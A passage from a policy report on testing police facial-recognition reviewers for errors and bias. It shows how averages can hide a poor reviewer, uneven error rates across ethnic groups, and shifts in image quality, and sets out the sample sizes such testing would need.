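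Combining the results of several reviewers gives a large sample sooner, but the average may hide a bad reviewer. If nine people make no mistakes in 100 tests each and a tenth makes 20, the team's error rate is 2%, but the tenth person's is 20%. Anyone whose photograph goes to that reviewer faces ten times the average risk of a mistake.

### Results by group and image quality

An average can also hide errors that fall mainly on one group. Reviewers may narrow or widen the racial gap in the algorithm's false matches, and a force cannot tell which without separate results for each group.

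Suppose a police force tests its reviewers on 300 false matches, 240 showing white people, 30 showing Asian people and 30 showing Black people, and the reviewers make no mistakes. Their overall error rate is probably below 1%. But for Asian people or Black people alone, a perfect score on 30 tests is compatible with an error rate of up to 9.5%. The force has good evidence only about white people, the group its software already handles best.

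Changes in image quality can distort comparisons of reviewers' error rates over time. Suppose that half of a force's probe images are clear and half are poor, and that reviewers accept 2% of the false matches with clear images and 20% with poor ones. Their average error rate is 11%. The next year, new cameras raise the share of clear images to 80%, but the reviewers' error rates worsen to 3% and 25%. The average still falls to 7.4%, so a chief constable who saw only the average would wrongly conclude that the reviewers had improved.

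Testers also need to consider ethnic group and image quality together. If reviewers make more mistakes with Black faces because more of those probe images are underexposed, better cameras may help. If the difference remains among equally clear images, the force needs different reviewers or better training. Testers can ask volunteers how they describe their ethnicity. In ordinary casework, the person in the probe image is unknown, and a reviewer's guess from a dark still could put the result in the wrong group.

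To show an error rate below 1% for each of four ethnic groups at three levels of image quality, testers would need 300 error-free tests in each of 12 categories, or 3,600 in all. Separate results for men and women would double that. No small force could run this many tests alone, but 3,600 is not much more than the 3,000 files that forces should already be auditing every year. A national body could send the same tests to every force and combine the results, which would also show whether reviewers in some forces make more errors than those in others.

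The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) urged every force to test routinely for bias and discriminatory outcomes. The government's planned law would require forces to provide independent evidence that the technology does not discriminate. It would make sense to require the same evidence about reviewers, because a force with unbiased software may still employ people who are worse at telling some groups' faces apart.
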